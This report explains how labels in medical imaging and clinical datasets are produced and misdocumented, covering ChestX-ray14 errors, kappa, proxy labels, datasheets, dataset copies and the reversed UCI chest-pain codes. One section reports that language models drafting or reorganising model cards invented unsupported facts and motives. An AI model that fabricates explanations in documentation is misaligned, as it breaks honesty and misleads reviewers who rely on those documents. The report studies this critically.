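| Billing code | A diagnosis the hospital entered for payment, usually after discharge | The code may reflect a suspicion or the payment rules | The codes, the period searched and any exclusions |
| Text mined from reports | Words a clinician wrote | The program misreads a sentence, or the clinician left the finding out | The program and version, and its treatment of uncertain or absent mentions |
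| One reader | One expert's opinion | Slips and personal thresholds | The reader's qualifications, instructions and information |
| Panel | The combined opinion of several experts | A single verdict hides disagreement | The number of readers per record, how often they agreed and how they settled differences |
| Laboratory test | A measurement | Patients whose doctors ordered no test have no result | The test, the cut-off, the time of the sample and the reasons for testing |
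| Later outcome | An event such as death or readmission | Events at other hospitals go unrecorded, and treatment changes the outcome | The follow-up period and the handling of patients who dropped out |

Labels based on billing codes need an exact definition. Suppose one developer labels a patient as having pneumonia after a single pneumonia code, while another requires two codes within 30 days. They would label some patients differently, yet both could truthfully write "labels from diagnosis codes". Imanov and colleagues class such labels as derived rather than observed, and require developers to state the time window and exclusion rules.

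The information available to the labeller also changes what a label means. Doctors diagnose pneumonia from symptoms and tests as well as images. *CheXpert* (2019), which describes a large collection of chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital, includes pneumonia as a label "despite being a clinical diagnosis", to represent images that suggest infection. The radiologists who labelled its test set saw only the images, so a positive label there means that the X-ray looks like pneumonia, but the patient may not have had it.

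Instructions matter most when one person assigns each label. For MURA, a Stanford collection of upper-limb X-rays, the radiologist who reported on each study also marked it normal or abnormal. Oakden-Rayner (2019), in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, relabelled 714 of the cases. The original label was "abnormal" for 92% of those with fractures but only 60% of those with degenerative joint disease. Each radiologist had been free to decide what "abnormal" meant, and the Stanford team suggested privately that many took it to mean abnormal for the patient's age.

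MURA's documentation gave the opposite impression by listing degenerative disease among the abnormalities that the labels cover. The dataset's creators had examined 100 studies marked abnormal and found the disease in 35. They had not examined the studies marked normal, which included the missed cases.

For a model that predicts future events, a reviewer also needs to know when the labelled event happened. Suppose a hospital tests a sepsis model that calculates each patient's risk every hour, and takes its labels from discharge codes, which don't show when the sepsis began. If a doctor started antibiotics at 6 a.m. and the model raised its first alarm at 8 a.m., the test would count the alarm as a success, even though it gave the doctor no new information. The model may even have used the antibiotic order as an input. To rule this out, a reviewer needs the time of the prediction, the time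 of the latest information used to make it, and the time of the labelled event.

### Uncertain and missing mentions

Programs that extract labels from reports have trouble with negation and doubt. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, describe an image from the Boston chest X-rays that the program labelled as pneumonia, although the radiologist had written that there was no consolidation to suggest pneumonia. They want dataset creators to publish the program's name, version and rules, and how it handles uncertain findings.

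That last item can change a dataset more than any misread sentence. Garbin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2021), in *Structured dataset documentation*, wrote a datasheet for the Stanford chest X-rays that includes the counts for each label. For pneumonia, the 223,414 training images divide as follows:

| Label from the report | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 6,039 | 2.7% |
| Negative | 2,799 | 1.3% |
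| Uncertain | 18,770 | 8.4% |
| Not mentioned | 195,806 | 87.6% |

There are three times as many uncertain images as positive ones. The training data has 2.7% pneumonia if a developer counts the uncertain images as negative, and 11.1% if the developer counts them as positive. In either case, the developer could say that they used the Stanford labels. The datasheet lists these options and others, such as ignoring the uncertain images, but only the model's developer can say which one they used.

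The *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge*, a competition to classify chest X-rays, used text-mined labels for training and radiologists' labels for testing, as Northfield's developer did. This is a sensible use of money, but the documentation should describe each kind of label separately.

### How far readers agree

If two people label the same records, a document can report how often they agreed. The raw percentage is hard to interpret when a disease is rare. Suppose two radiologists read 1,000 X-rays, and each calls 10% of them positive:

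| | Second reader positive | Second reader negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader positive | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| First reader negative | 50 | 850 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

They agree on 900 of the 1,000 images, or 90%. But two people who each picked 10% of the images at random would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of them. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the readers achieved:

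κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa is only 0.44 here, despite 90% agreement, because the readers agreed on just 50 of the 150 images that at least one of them called positive.

Kappa also depends on how common the disease is. If each reader had called half the images positive and they had still agreed on 90%, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80. A reviewer therefore can't rank two datasets by kappa alone, and should ask for the two-by-two table.

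When there are many categories, many labels can be in dispute even if kappa is high. In *A multi-task and explainable swin transformer framework for cross-scale computational pathology*, two pathologists reviewed 1,555 tissue images of eight types, and kappa between their judgements and the original labels was 0.82. If the eight types were equally common, chance agreement would be 12.5%, and that kappa would correspond to agreement on about 84% of images, with roughly one label in six in dispute.

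#### Panels

A panel can correct one reader's mistakes. If three readers each detect 80% of cases and their errors are independent, a majority vote detects 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 90%. The gain is smaller when all three miss the same faint shadows, and neither kappa nor a majority vote reveals errors that every reader makes.

The labels also depend on which readers are on the panel. In *Hurdles to Artificial Intelligence Deployment*, Abdalla and Fine (2023) simulated different panels drawn from eight radiologists who had labeled 500 X-rays in the Stanford test set, and measured how well the panels' "gold" labels agreed. They advise dataset creators to report this disagreement as a property of the labels and, where appropriate, to keep soft labels, which record, for example, that three of five readers saw pneumonia instead of reducing the vote to "yes".

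Even for this well-documented test set, descriptions of the panel differ. Garbin and colleagues write that three of the five voting radiologists were fixed and the other two were chosen at random from the remaining five, which allows ten panels. A catalogue entry, *CheXpert chest radiograph test annotations (8 radiologists, 500 images, 14 classes)* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and Ko, 2019), describes all five as chosen at random from the eight, which allows 56. The entry may describe the later simulation rather than the original labels, but a reader who found only one of these documents would have no reason to doubt it.

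### What label errors do to a test

When test labels contain errors, a model's correct predictions can be scored as wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, and the labels have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The labels then miss 10 of the patients with pneumonia and wrongly mark 45 of the other 900 as having it.

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
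| Labelled positive | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Labelled negative | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Only 90 of the 135 positive labels, or two thirds, are correct. A perfect model would flag exactly the 100 patients with pneumonia. Because it would flag only 90 of the 135 patients labelled positive, its measured sensitivity would be 0.67. Its measured specificity would be 0.99 (855 of 865).

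A perfect model's measured sensitivity always equals the positive predictive value of the labels, so it falls as the disease becomes rarer:

| Prevalence | Positive labels that are correct | Measured sensitivity of a perfect model |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 270 of 305 | 0.89 |
| 10% | 90 of 135 | 0.67 |
| 2% | 18 of 67 | 0.27 |

Label errors also shrink the measured difference between good and mediocre models. At 10% prevalence, a model with a true sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 would have a measured sensitivity of about 0.63 on these labels, if its errors were unrelated to the label errors. The perfect model's true sensitivity for pneumonia is ten percentage points higher, but the test would show a difference of about three.

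However, a model's errors are often related to errors in the labels, which can make the model look better than it is. If the same program labelled the training and test data, a model may learn the program's mistakes and still score well, which Oakden-Rayner calls failing silently. A model that copied the labels exactly would score 1.00 for both sensitivity and specificity while missing a tenth of the ill patients and raising 45 false alarms.

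To estimate the distortion, a reviewer needs the sensitivity and specificity of the labels themselves. Experts therefore have to recheck a sample of negative labels as well as positive ones, which MURA's creators did not do.

### The ChestX-ray14 labels

The best-known dispute over clinical labels concerns the NIH Clinical Center chest X-rays that Zech and colleagues later used. In *ChestX-ray8*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) first released 108,948 of them with eight disease labels. An expanded version, ChestX-ray14, has 14 labels and 112,120 images from 30,805 patients.

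The NIH team searched the radiologists' reports with two programs that recognise disease names. It then applied handwritten grammatical rules to discard mentions that were negated ("no evidence of") or uncertain ("may represent"). The team labelled a report "normal" if the programs found no disease in it.

When the team added the six new labels, it also updated the text mining, and the old labels changed considerably. The number of images rose by only 3%, but those labelled with atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung) doubled from 5,789 to 11,535, and those labelled with a nodule tripled from 1,971 to 6,323. If a developer writes "NIH chest X-ray labels" without a version, reviewers can't tell which set of labels was used.

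#### The makers' accuracy claims

Wang and colleagues had no expert labels for their images, so they checked the programs against reports. They first used 2,435 reports from a public Indiana collection that people had already annotated. Overall, 90% of the labels the programs assigned were correct, but the figure for pneumonia was 66%. For the 14-label version, two annotators also marked findings in 900 of the NIH's own reports, and the overall figure rose to 94%.

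According to Oakden-Rayner, the paper and the dataset's FAQ give the expected accuracy of the labels as above 90%. That is a very low standard for a rare finding. Only 1.2% of the images have a pneumonia label, so if these labels reflect the true prevalence, a program that never reported pneumonia would be about 99% accurate. More importantly, both checks, like the Boston team's, compared the labels with reports, not with the X-rays.

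#### A radiologist looks at the images

Oakden-Rayner checked 50 random images for each label to see whether the finding was visible, first accepting anything plausible and then applying a stricter rule closer to normal clinical practice. The table shows the percentage of positive labels that were correct under each rule, for seven of the labels.

| Label | NIH reports | Images, permissive rule | Images, clinical rule |
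|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 94% | 90% | 90% |
| Pleural effusion | 95% | 74% | 70% |
| Cardiomegaly | 97% | 70% | 52% |
| Infiltration | 96% | 66% | 36% |
| Pneumonia | 89% | 60% | 50% |
| Fibrosis | 92% | 46% | 26% |
| Emphysema | 100% | 14% | 10% |

The emphysema result arose because the word has two meanings. It usually refers to a lung disease, but "subcutaneous emphysema" is air trapped under the skin, and 86% of the images had that instead. The label had scored 100% against the reports, probably because the annotators accepted the word as the programs did. A perfect detector of the lung disease would have a sensitivity of only about 0.14 on these labels. Yet when Wang and colleagues trained a neural network on the 14 labels, its second-highest score was for emphysema, at 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The network had evidently learned to predict the label, even though the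 label usually marked a different condition.

The label for pneumothorax, or air around a collapsed lung, has a different flaw, although it looks like the best in the table. In 80% of the positive cases, the patient already had a chest drain, the tube that treats the condition, and often the lung no longer looked collapsed. A model could score well by recognising drains, and would then miss the untreated patients who most need an alarm. Among images without a drain, only 60% of the positive labels were correct, though that figure is based on about ten images.

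Oakden-Rayner's review was done by one radiologist, who had no clinical information and saw images with much less detail than the originals. With 50 images per label, the 95% interval for pneumonia runs from 46% to 72%, which includes the 66% from the makers' first check. The review covered only images that already had the label, so it cannot show how many cases the labels missed. Even with these limits, the emphysema label is unreliable, with an interval of 7% to 26%.

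Another team had found similar problems with the pneumonia labels. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) trained CheXNet, a neural network that estimates the probability of pneumonia, on ChestX-ray14. Oakden-Rayner reports that they had radiologists relabel a test set and then scored the original labels against the new ones. The original labels scored 0.288 on F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, while individual radiologists scored between 0.35 and 0.44. The radiologists' low scores suggest that pneumonia is hard to diagnose from an image alone.

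#### Would a datasheet and model card have helped?

In 2022, Christian Garbin and Oge Marques used this dataset and CheXNet to demonstrate a datasheet and a model card in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that structured documents would help people detect problems early. This case is a good test of that argument because the problems with the labels are known.

A datasheet compiled from the makers' paper can expose several weaknesses: software produced the labels, the labels were checked against reports, and the first check found only 66% of the pneumonia labels correct. Because a datasheet includes a question about errors and noise, a blank or a bare "above 90%" would look inadequate. A careful reviewer could conclude that somebody ought to look at the images.

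But the same datasheet would omit the emphysema mix-up and the chest drains, because neither was in the makers' paper. A datasheet can list only faults that someone has already found. After 2019, someone writing the datasheet could cite Oakden-Rayner's review under known errors, so later users would not have to rediscover them.

The model card gives less space to how the labels were made. *A template for model cards* (Garbin, 2021) provides a blank form headed "CheXNet" with the nine parts that Mitchell and colleagues proposed. None is specifically about labels. Someone filling in the form can describe them under training or evaluation data, but could complete every part without mentioning that a program had extracted the labels from the reports.

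The datasheet for the Stanford X-rays was written by Garbin and colleagues, who include creators of the dataset. It explains exactly how three different procedures produced the training, validation and test labels. They call extracting labels from text "inherently imprecise" and point readers to a newer program that shows some of the old one's limitations. But they answer the question about missing information with "All instances are complete", although 87.6% of training images have a blank for pneumonia. The blanks appear in the datasheet's table of label counts, so a reviewer who read only the direct answer would wrongly think nothing was missing.

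By contrast, the Radiological Society of North America's online catalogue has a very short entry for the NIH dataset, *ChestX-ray8 (also referred to as ChestX-ray14)* (Summers, 2017). The entry dates from January 2026, more than six years after Oakden-Rayner's review. It identifies text mining as the source of the labels but gives no accuracy figure or warning about any label. It also lists exact counts as missing from "the article", although Wang and colleagues give them.

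#### Which labels did the developer use?

Others have since repaired parts of the dataset. Google Research's *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels* describes how radiologists reviewed about 37,000 images from ChestX-ray14 and an Indian hospital group. *Deep learning for distinguishing normal versus abnormal chest radiographs* provides expert labels for some of the NIH images. *NEATX* adds tube annotations made by non-experts and describes the procedure in a Healthsheet. With annotations like these, a reviewer could test a pneumothorax model separately on patients with and without drains.

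As a result, "trained on ChestX-ray14" no longer identifies the labels. The reviewer has to ask which labels the developer used for training, and whether the test set had expert labels or the original ones.

### Label errors in newer datasets

Errors on this scale also occur outside old collections of X-rays. In *MedCalc*, a benchmark for medical calculations such as risk scores, each item's label is a numerical answer. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes how AI agents recalculated the answers to MedCalc's 1,047 test items. For 887 items, a large majority of the agents' attempts agreed with one another. Of these items, 220 had a new answer that differed from the original by more than 5%, and the agents concluded that another 66 had no valid answer.

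Those 286 items are 27.3% of the test set. This error rate treats all 160 unresolved items as correctly labeled; among the resolved items, the rate was 32%. A separate audit of the original labels found an error rate of 26.6%. Some of the new answers may be wrong, since agents that share a misunderstanding could outvote a correct label, but the agreement between the two methods makes a large error rate likely. A difference of a few points between two models on the original test would be weak evidence that one is better.

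Rafferty and Rajan had two radiologists review labels from the Boston and Stanford chest X-rays and also found substantial disagreement. Expert labels would also contain errors. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) cites estimates that radiologists make errors in 3–5% of their daily work and that readers disagree in nearly 25% of cases on some tasks. At 2% prevalence, a 3% false-positive rate would produce more incorrect positive labels than correct ones.

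Software can look for labels that may be wrong, typically by flagging records where a trained model confidently predicts a different label. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* found that one widely used method of this kind missed many wrong labels, especially when label errors had already damaged the model used for checking. If a datasheet mentions automatic cleaning, the reviewer should still ask how many labels a person rechecked and how many of those were wrong.

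Another solution is to avoid text mining. *A comprehensive bedside chest radiography dataset* presents intensive care X-rays with structured reports in which radiologists itemise and grade findings. No program has to interpret free text, but the labels still depend on the radiologists' judgement.

### Labels that stand in for something else

A proxy can be free of errors and still be the wrong label. The most influential example is the algorithm Alderman and colleagues mention, which used spending on care as a proxy for illness. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) examined it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*.

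American health systems used the algorithm to choose patients for an extra-care programme meant for those with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted each patient's care costs for the following year. Partly because Black patients had poorer access to care, their costs were lower than those of equally ill white patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The researchers estimated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

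The usual checks would have found little wrong, because the algorithm didn't use race as an input and predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Subgroup results cannot detect the fault. In a hypothetical hospital, two groups are equally ill, but the hospital spends $10,000 a year on each patient in the first and $7,000 on each patient in the second. The model card for a model that predicts both figures exactly would report perfect and equal performance. But if the hospital offers extra care to anyone with a predicted cost above $8,000, only patients in the first group get it.

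A datasheet alone would probably have recorded the choice of cost as the label without revealing the problem. Even the Healthsheet's question about gold standards and proxies might not have exposed it, because billing records are an excellent standard for cost. Cost becomes a proxy only when someone uses it to measure need, and the dataset's creators may not know that anyone will.

A reviewer can see the mismatch without access to patient records by comparing the label's definition ("cost") with the model's intended use ("patients who need extra care"). To suspect harm, though, the reviewer must also know that spending varies between groups with the same illness. The STANDING Together recommendation to identify labels at high risk of bias would help, provided the dataset's creators knew this themselves.

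Neither document normally includes the data needed to measure the harm. Obermeyer and colleagues had a second measure of health for the same patients, the number of active chronic conditions. They also trained new models with different labels and found that predicting chronic conditions instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. Imanov and colleagues ask developers to plan a similar comparison when labels come from rules or other indirect sources. Developers should explain why they chose the label definition and how they would repeat the main experiments with alternatives.

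A hospital considering such a model could ask the developer for a table showing the average number of chronic conditions at each level of risk score, separately for each ethnic group. If the developer cannot supply it, the hospital can run the model on its own past patients and count their conditions.

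## How documentation is written, copied and kept current, and where errors enter

People often write datasheets and model cards after the dataset is finished and those who collected it have moved on. Others then copy the dataset, with or without its documentation, and the data may change while the documentation stays the same. Errors can enter at any of these points.

### People filling in the form

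For *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (2022), Heger, Marquis and colleagues interviewed 14 people at a large technology company twice each. Between the interviews, in the summer of 2020, each participant tried to write a datasheet for a dataset they had recently worked with, using 51 questions from the datasheet by Gebru and colleagues and a good example. The datasets contained text, images, audio, event logs and business metrics, not patient records.

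Only one of the 11 distinct datasheets from the exercise had consistently detailed answers. Its author spent five to six hours on the exercise, while the others spent between half an hour and three hours. Most people answered the first part of a question and skipped the part that asked for details. One wrote "Yes the comments are labeled" but didn't say how. Five saw no tasks for which their dataset would be unsuitable.

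When participants didn't know an answer, they often left it blank or wrote that they were unsure. Some looked through existing documents, but only one asked a colleague to confirm an answer. Those who worked with finished datasets often didn't know how the data had been collected, while those closer to the source had trouble with the questions on preprocessing and labels. The same would happen at Northfield, where no one could complete the datasheet alone. The archive staff know whom their query excluded, the radiologists know what instructions they followed, and the developer knows how the split was made.

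Participants also saw little reason to put effort into documentation. "Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork," one told the interviewers. Several thought the code that produced the dataset was its best documentation, partly because separate documents go out of date. That may work for a colleague who has access to the code, but a hospital committee doesn't have that access.

Heger and colleagues did not intend this as a test of datasheets, and the conditions were unfavourable. Participants got all the questions at once, after the data existed, whereas Gebru and colleagues wanted creators to answer them stage by stage. Ten of the 14 also chose datasets that were still growing, although the form was designed for fixed ones. But if a hospital asked a company for a datasheet, the company would probably do much the same, sending an employee a long form about data that someone else collected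 years ago.

### Software that prompts the writer

*Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023) describes DocML, a tool they built to improve model cards. It adds a panel to the notebook program in which many data scientists write and run code. The panel lists the sections of a model card, explains each one and links to good examples. It also connects sections to the code they describe, and warns writers who export a card with empty sections.

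Sixteen data scientists took part in a test, eight with DocML and eight without. They all received a notebook and an incomplete model card that contradicted the notebook in three places, but nobody told them about the contradictions. In the first task, they chose between two models and completed the documentation for their choice. In the second, they built a new model and updated the card. Each task took about 20 minutes.

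| Result | With DocML | Without DocML |
|---|---|---|
| People who added ethical considerations | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| People whose card and notebook notes were out of step after the first task | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Planted contradictions corrected | 9 of 24 | 10 of 24 |

The ethics result is weak evidence that DocML has an effect. All three people who wrote about ethics were in the DocML group, which would happen 10% of the time if the tool had no effect. A technical fault kept one of the three from using the tool until the end of the second task. Without that person, two of seven people in the DocML group wrote about ethics and none of the eight in the other group did, a result that would happen by chance 20% of the time.

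DocML seemed to help people keep two sets of notes consistent, since it stores the card inside the notebook. But both groups missed most of the planted errors, even though the correct information was in the notebook. Prompts may get people to write about a neglected subject, but in this test they did not get people to check what the card already contained.

### What a program can fill in

Software can fill in some of a dataset's documentation. *Open Datasheets* (Cintron Roman, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2023) presents a web tool that reads a data file and fills in its size, the names and types of its fields, and some sample values. The publisher still has to write the rest, because the data alone don't show whether people consented or how their demographic details were obtained.

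For the Northfield dataset, the work could be divided as follows.

| Subject | What a program can compute from the files | What only the makers know |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | The number of different patient codes | Whether one person could have two codes |
| Missing values | Ethnicity is blank for a fifth of patients, all at Eastbrook | The clerks did not ask |
| Eligibility | The range of ages and dates | Whom the archive query left out, and why |
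| Duplicates | Which images are identical or nearly so | Whether a repeat is a copying error or a second X-ray |
| Labels | The number of positive labels in each part of the split | What instructions the radiologists received |
| Split | Whether any patient code is in two parts | Why the developer chose those patients for testing |

Developers should automate the middle column, since people miscount and forget to update totals. Automated answers still depend on correct field definitions. A program can correctly count the patients with code 4 and still report the wrong thing if the documentation gives the wrong meaning for that code.

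### Cards drafted by language models

Language models can attempt more of the form because they can read the papers and code in which the makers explained their choices. In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well ten models could write a model card or a data card from a research paper alone. The benchmark has 2,541 reference cards, based on the paper, the code repository and the Hugging Face page for each model or dataset. Three other language models then rated a sample of 500 entries from 1 to 5 for qualities such as accuracy and usefulness.

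| | Model cards | Data cards |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average rating | 4.55 | 4.30 |
| Lowest average rating | 3.23 | 3.06 |
| Reference fields that the top-rated model filled in | 79% | 70% |

All ten models did worse on data cards. Zhang and colleagues say this is because the papers tend to describe datasets only briefly. On average, the models filled in more than 70% of explicit fields, such as model details and performance, but less than half of the fields on ethics and maintenance. In a further test, giving the models access to the code repository and web page made almost no difference, so they were also overlooking information they had.

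The ratings need some caution because language models also wrote the reference cards, although people checked samples. The top-rated model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, selected the evidence for those cards, which may have given it an advantage. All ten models are well behind the best available in late 2026, which would probably overlook less but still could not find reasons that nobody wrote down.

For *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) removed the cards of 48 popular models on Hugging Face and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write new ones from the remaining files and associated papers, with a citation for every piece of information. A jury of language models judged 26 of the 48 new cards (54%) entirely correct and found one to three incorrect sections in each of the other 22.

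About 60% of the errors were mismatches with the cited source, such as a wrong dataset size. About 23% were unsupported guesses, such as one card's claim, inferred from a model's name, that the model specialised in a particular language. The remaining 17% were citations that the jury could not verify, some only because the researchers had removed or shortened files to fit the jury's limits.

Nobody checked the jury's verdicts by hand, and one juror was the model that had written the cards. More importantly, the jury compared each card only with the files the card cited, so it would have counted a card as correct even if the card had copied an error from its source.

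The blanks in the new cards are also informative, because the model had instructions to write "Insufficient information" when the files lacked an answer.

| Section left empty | Original cards | Generated cards |
|---|---|---|
| Which training datasets the developer used | 3 of 48 | 17 of 48 |
| How the developer processed the training data | 20 of 48 | 7 of 48 |

The program apparently recovered processing steps that developers had left out of the card. But it often could not identify the training data, probably because the developers had named them only in the card.

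In a separate experiment, Toma and colleagues told a language model to rearrange the text of the original cards under standard headings without adding anything. It still added or misread information in 147 of 1,440 sections (10%). The sections on intended users and ethics had the most errors, but eight of the 48 cards also had errors in the section on why the developers chose their training data. There, the language model had made up reasons, probably from details such as the size of the model the card described.

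An invented motive is especially dangerous in a clinical document. A language model might write that Eastbrook withheld its missing ethnicity data to protect privacy, when the hospital never collected them. A reviewer would have no reason to question this plausible explanation, but it would hide the real reason and suggest that the data exist. A developer who uses a language model for a first draft should have someone involved in the data collection confirm every explanation, and record who did so.

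### Formats that software can read

A datasheet in ordinary prose is hard for software to check. In *Datasheets for Healthcare AI*, Siddik and Pandit (2024) designed a datasheet with 55 fields in JSON, a common text format in which each piece of information has a name. The fields include the period covered, patients' ages and ethnicity, missing information and the reasons for it, and restrictions on reuse. None of the ten sections is devoted to labels. Siddik and Pandit found no real health dataset on Kaggle or Hugging Face with enough documentation to fill in the form, so they tried it on hypothetical datasets. Croissant, from the industry group MLCommons, is a more general machine-readable format for machine learning datasets.

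With a format like this, a program could check whether:

- every required field has an answer, and dates and numbers are in the right form
- the number of patients in each part of the split adds up to the total
- the counts in the document match the files
- the licence permits the planned use
- the document describes this version of the dataset or an older one

These checks are most useful after a dataset changes. Suppose 50 of Northfield's patients withdraw and the staff delete their records. The files now contain 9,950 patient codes, but the datasheet still gives 10,000. A program that compares the two after every change would find the difference at once, while a person rereading the datasheet would see nothing wrong. A participant in Heger and colleagues' study said they would not have much confidence in a datasheet written two years earlier. An automatic comparison would justify more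 confidence in the counts, but not in explanations such as "Withheld to protect privacy", which would pass every check whether or not they were true.

### What copies lose

Many people get medical datasets from copies uploaded by other users rather than from the makers. *Copycats* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues, 2024) examined how Kaggle, Hugging Face and other sites share 30 heavily cited datasets, ten of them medical. It found vague licences, duplicates, missing metadata and a lack of permanent identifiers that would let a reader trace a copy to its source. Hugging Face provides documentation templates but does not require anyone to complete them. Of the platforms the paper discusses, only PhysioNet, which hosts the Boston chest X-rays, consistently collects detailed documentation.

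A medical dataset usually starts with images, labels, a licence, and a table of details such as each patient's code, age and sex. Someone who wants to train a model quickly needs only the images and labels, and may upload a copy with nothing else. Users of that copy cannot split the data by patient or compare results for men and women. They may also assume that the dataset's makers removed the patient details for privacy, when the uploader left them out for convenience.

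The conditions of use can disappear in the same way. Johnson and colleagues forbid users to share the Boston X-rays or try to identify patients, and require them to release their code with any publication. People who downloaded an unauthorised copy might never learn of these conditions. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (2025) found that 44% of licences for competition datasets were restrictive and only 25% were permissive. Custom licences made up 29%, so users often have to read the licence itself to find out what is allowed.

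Corrections rarely reach the copies because dataset makers tend to announce them informally. The website for LIDC-IDRI, a collection of lung scans, points out errors and updated labels in red text. Someone who downloaded a copy elsewhere would never see it. The NIH chest X-ray website hosts later datasets derived from the X-rays, alongside job advertisements. Jiménez-Sánchez (2025) describes a continually updated review that links medical imaging datasets to the research materials that build on them, which should make later corrections easier to find.

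Copies can also end up inside other datasets. Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Collections*, analysed 565,000 three-dimensional scans from 1,034 public datasets. They looked for duplicates with perceptual hashing, which reduces each scan to a short fingerprint that changes little when someone resizes or slightly edits the image. They found at least 118,000 duplicate pairs, involving 65,000 scans (about 12% of the total). There are more pairs than scans because each copy pairs with every other copy, so four copies of one scan make six pairs.

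Data reused across datasets can be hard to trace. For example, the liver scans in LiTS are also in AbdomenCT-1K and CT-ORG, and AbdomenAtlas 1.1 later incorporated both of those datasets. A developer could train on CT-ORG and test on AbdomenCT-1K without realising that they overlap. Kirchhoff and colleagues published their fingerprints so that others can look for overlaps. Since hashing misses some duplicates, they also propose a machine-readable record called MAP, which lists a collection's sources, known overlaps and decisions about duplicates.

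### The UCI Heart Disease files

Copying can also preserve an error in the original documentation. The University of California, Irvine (UCI) hosts a heart disease dataset collected in the 1980s in Cleveland, Budapest, Switzerland and Long Beach. Teachers and researchers have used it for decades. One column codes the type of chest pain from 1 to 4, and the documentation explains each code. *Typical Angina, Reversed* (Pattabhi, 2026) showed that these explanations are in reverse order for all four sites.

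| Stored code | Documented meaning | Correct meaning | Cleveland patients | Share with coronary artery disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Typical angina | No chest pain | 23 | 30.4% |
| 2 | Atypical angina | Non-anginal pain | 50 | 18% |
| 3 | Non-anginal pain | Atypical angina | 86 | 21% |
| 4 | No chest pain ("asymptomatic") | Typical angina | 144 | 72.9% |

Typical angina, which is pain behind the breastbone that comes on with exertion and eases with rest, is the type of chest pain that most strongly suggests coronary artery disease. Yet according to the documentation, patients without chest pain were more than twice as likely to have the disease as patients with typical angina. The public files show this contradiction with basic cardiology.

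#### The evidence

For Cleveland, Pattabhi compared the files with a 1986 paper on 303 patients at the same clinic. The number of patients with each extent of disease matched exactly, so the paper and the files evidently describe the same people. The paper also has a table of chest pain by sex and disease, with 16 figures. None matched the files under the documented meanings, but 15 matched when the order of the meanings was reversed. No whole number of patients gives the remaining figure, 27% of 34. There are 24 ways to assign the four meanings to the four codes, and apart from the reversed order, none matched more than nine figures.

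The 1986 paper also reported a logistic regression formula that predicts disease from age, sex and chest pain. Pattabhi recalculated it from the UCI files.

| | Constant | Age | Sex | Chest pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 1986 | −2.29 | 0.07 | −0.85 | −1.10 |
| UCI codes as stored | −7.77 | 0.07 | −0.85 | +1.10 |
| UCI codes reversed | −2.29 | 0.07 | −0.85 | −1.10 |

This is what a reversal should do. Reversing a code *k* from 1 to 4 gives 5 − *k*. If the formula contains *b* × *k*, then:

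*b* × *k* = 5*b* − *b* × (5 − *k*)

The chest pain coefficient therefore changes sign, and the constant increases by 5*b*. Here, −7.77 + 5 × 1.10 = −2.27, which matches the published −2.29 apart from rounding.

For the other three sites, the original records show whether each patient's pain had the three features of typical angina. All three were present in 335 of the 352 patients with code 4, which supposedly means no pain, and none were present in 22 of the 23 with code 1, which supposedly means typical angina. The Cleveland file with these details is corrupted, so the case for that site depends on the 1986 paper. The two kinds of evidence agree, and it is hard to think of another explanation that fits both.

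#### Thirty-six years of copies

The mistake dates from March 1990 or earlier, because a version of the Cleveland file from that month already has the wrong meanings written out as words. Pattabhi found the same wrong meanings in several widely used copies, including those on OpenML and in the Penn Machine Learning Benchmarks. Two Kaggle copies with the wrong words have about 400,000 downloads in total.

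In another Kaggle copy, downloaded 386,000 times, someone swapped codes 1 and 4, renumbered the codes from 0, and reversed the outcome, so that sick patients appear healthy. The page does not explain the codes. The copy has 1,025 rows but only 302 different patients, so a random split would put some of the same patients in both the training and test sets.

Pattabhi searched for papers that used SHAP, a method for estimating how much each input raises or lowers a model's prediction, to see how researchers had interpreted the chest pain column. Of 150 randomly chosen records, 124 were readable, and 32 of those stated whether a particular type of chest pain raised or lowered the risk. The stated direction was wrong in 25 of the 32 (78%). The documentation error accounted for 22 of these, and the other three had different causes, such as a reversed outcome.

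Nine of the 22 papers offered a medical explanation for the result. One acknowledged that it might seem counterintuitive but described asymptomatic chest pain as "actually the most severe out of the four types". None of the 124 papers identified the error. Of the seven papers that reported a plausible direction, at least six reached it through another mistake or inconsistency. In two, a reversed outcome appears to have cancelled out the reversed codes.

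The search covered only papers containing the words "asymptomatic" and "SHAP", so 78% is not an estimate for all research on these data. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, first classified the papers. Pattabhi later reclassified a sample of 50 and agreed with Claude on 42 (κ = 0.73). Some judgements are therefore debatable, but the error clearly misled many researchers.

#### What happened to the models

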